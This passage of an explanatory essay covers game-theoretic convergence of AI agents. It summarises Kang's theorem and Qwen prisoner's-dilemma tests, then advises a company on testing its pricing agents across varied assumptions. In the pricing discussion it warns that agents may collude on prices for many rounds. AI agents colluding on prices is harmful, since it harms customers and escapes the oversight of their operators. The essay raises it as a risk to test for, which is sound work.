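*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, March 2026) gives a more optimistic result. Agents that learn and respond reasonably will eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, without special training. "Reasonably" means that they update their beliefs about the opponent by Bayes' rule and eventually choose nearly best replies to those beliefs. Instead of finding the best reply at every move, an agent can pick one guess about the opponent's strategy at random, according to its current beliefs, and respond to that guess. The loss from this shortcut disappears as the agent learns which strategies fit the opponent's play.

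The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The game has no last round, and players care less about later payoffs.
- Everybody sees every action.
- No player rules out in advance something that will actually happen. An agent that responds to one guess at a time must also have the opponent's true strategy on its list of possibilities.
- Every player learns and responds in the way described.

The proof also leaves out some games of conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors.

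These assumptions allow agents to start with doubts about each other's types, but they exclude both of the company's cases, because the pricing agents have a last round, from which backward induction starts, and the payment agents can't see whether their messages have arrived. The theorem also excludes an opponent that actually follows a fixed plan, unless that plan is eventually close to a best reply. It guarantees only that play eventually approaches equilibrium, not that it does so within a 20-round task.

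The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium could be permanent cooperation or permanent defection. Kang tested pairs of copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games lasting at least 200 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pairs' late choices always fitted some equilibrium, but both mutual cooperation and mutual defection counted as fitting one.

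In a stricter test, the agents were told to expect a particular cooperative strategy, and only play that matched it counted as a success. When the model acted directly, or first predicted only the opponent's next move, its play never matched in the late rounds. It needed no extra training to do better, but it did need a good deal of help from a surrounding program. When the model guessed the opponent's strategy from a supplied list and the program worked out the consequences of each possible response, its play matched 99.5 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. This fell to 73 per cent when the agents also had to learn their payoffs from noisy results.

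### How to report a prediction

Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that someone who only wants to predict a system should look at all its equilibria, while someone building it also has to get the agents to choose the same good equilibrium. Otherwise each agent may play its part in the equilibrium it prefers, and their combined actions may not be an equilibrium.

For the pricing agents, a useful report would give a range of outcomes and the assumptions behind each. If 1 per cent of models reciprocate, the task lasts 20 rounds and one agent moves first, agents that reason fully will collude for at least 13 rounds. If both agents move at the same time and compare only the two simple plans, constant competition remains an equilibrium. We therefore can't rule out collusion just because the agents know when the task ends.

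The report should therefore state what each agent is assumed to know about the payoffs, the last round, the other agent's version and prompt, and which messages have arrived. It should also state how far the agents are assumed to reason, and whether each expects the other to reason as far.

The company should then vary these assumptions. It could set the share of reciprocators to 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent, and try other fixed plans as well as tit-for-tat. It could run tasks of 1, 6, 20 and 1,000 rounds, and have the agents move in turn as well as simultaneously. If the result changes sharply between two settings, the company should test more values between them and choose a design well away from the change. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

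Hammond and colleagues point out that developers still mostly test AI systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact with each other. They recommend testing agents together, including in open-ended simulations, and studying how well the results match real use. For the pricing agents, this means comparing the simulated prices with the prices they actually set, especially in the last few days.
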